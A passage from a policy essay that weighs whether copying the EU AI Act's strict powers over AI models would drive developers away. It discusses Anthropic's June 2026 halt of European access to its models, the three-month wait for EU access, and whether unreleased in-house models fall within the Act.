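Copying strict powers might leave each regulator with fewer models to examine if those powers drive companies away. Europe has had delays, but there is little evidence that the AI Act caused them. In June 2026 Anthropic halted access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) reported as a "wake-up call" for Europe. The Commission could not yet fine anyone under the Act's rules for models, and the White House was pushing for limits on Anthropic's models that month, so American policy is a more likely explanation for the halt than EU law.

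In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months for access. Governments that depend on a developer's goodwill can expect such waits, which is an argument for compulsory access. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) described a study that attributed slower releases of language models to a different body of EU law, its data protection rules.

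Withholding a model may not free a company from the Act. Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that companies cannot assume a model they keep in-house is out of scope, though the Commission would first have to establish that the Act covers unreleased models. A company that only delays its European launch gains less, because it would still have to notify the Commission of a very large training run on time.

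Copying the powers would also make avoidance less attractive. A developer can avoid one market's rules by selling only in others. But a developer that left the EU market would lose European sales and still have to comply if its home country and other large markets required the same documents and tests.
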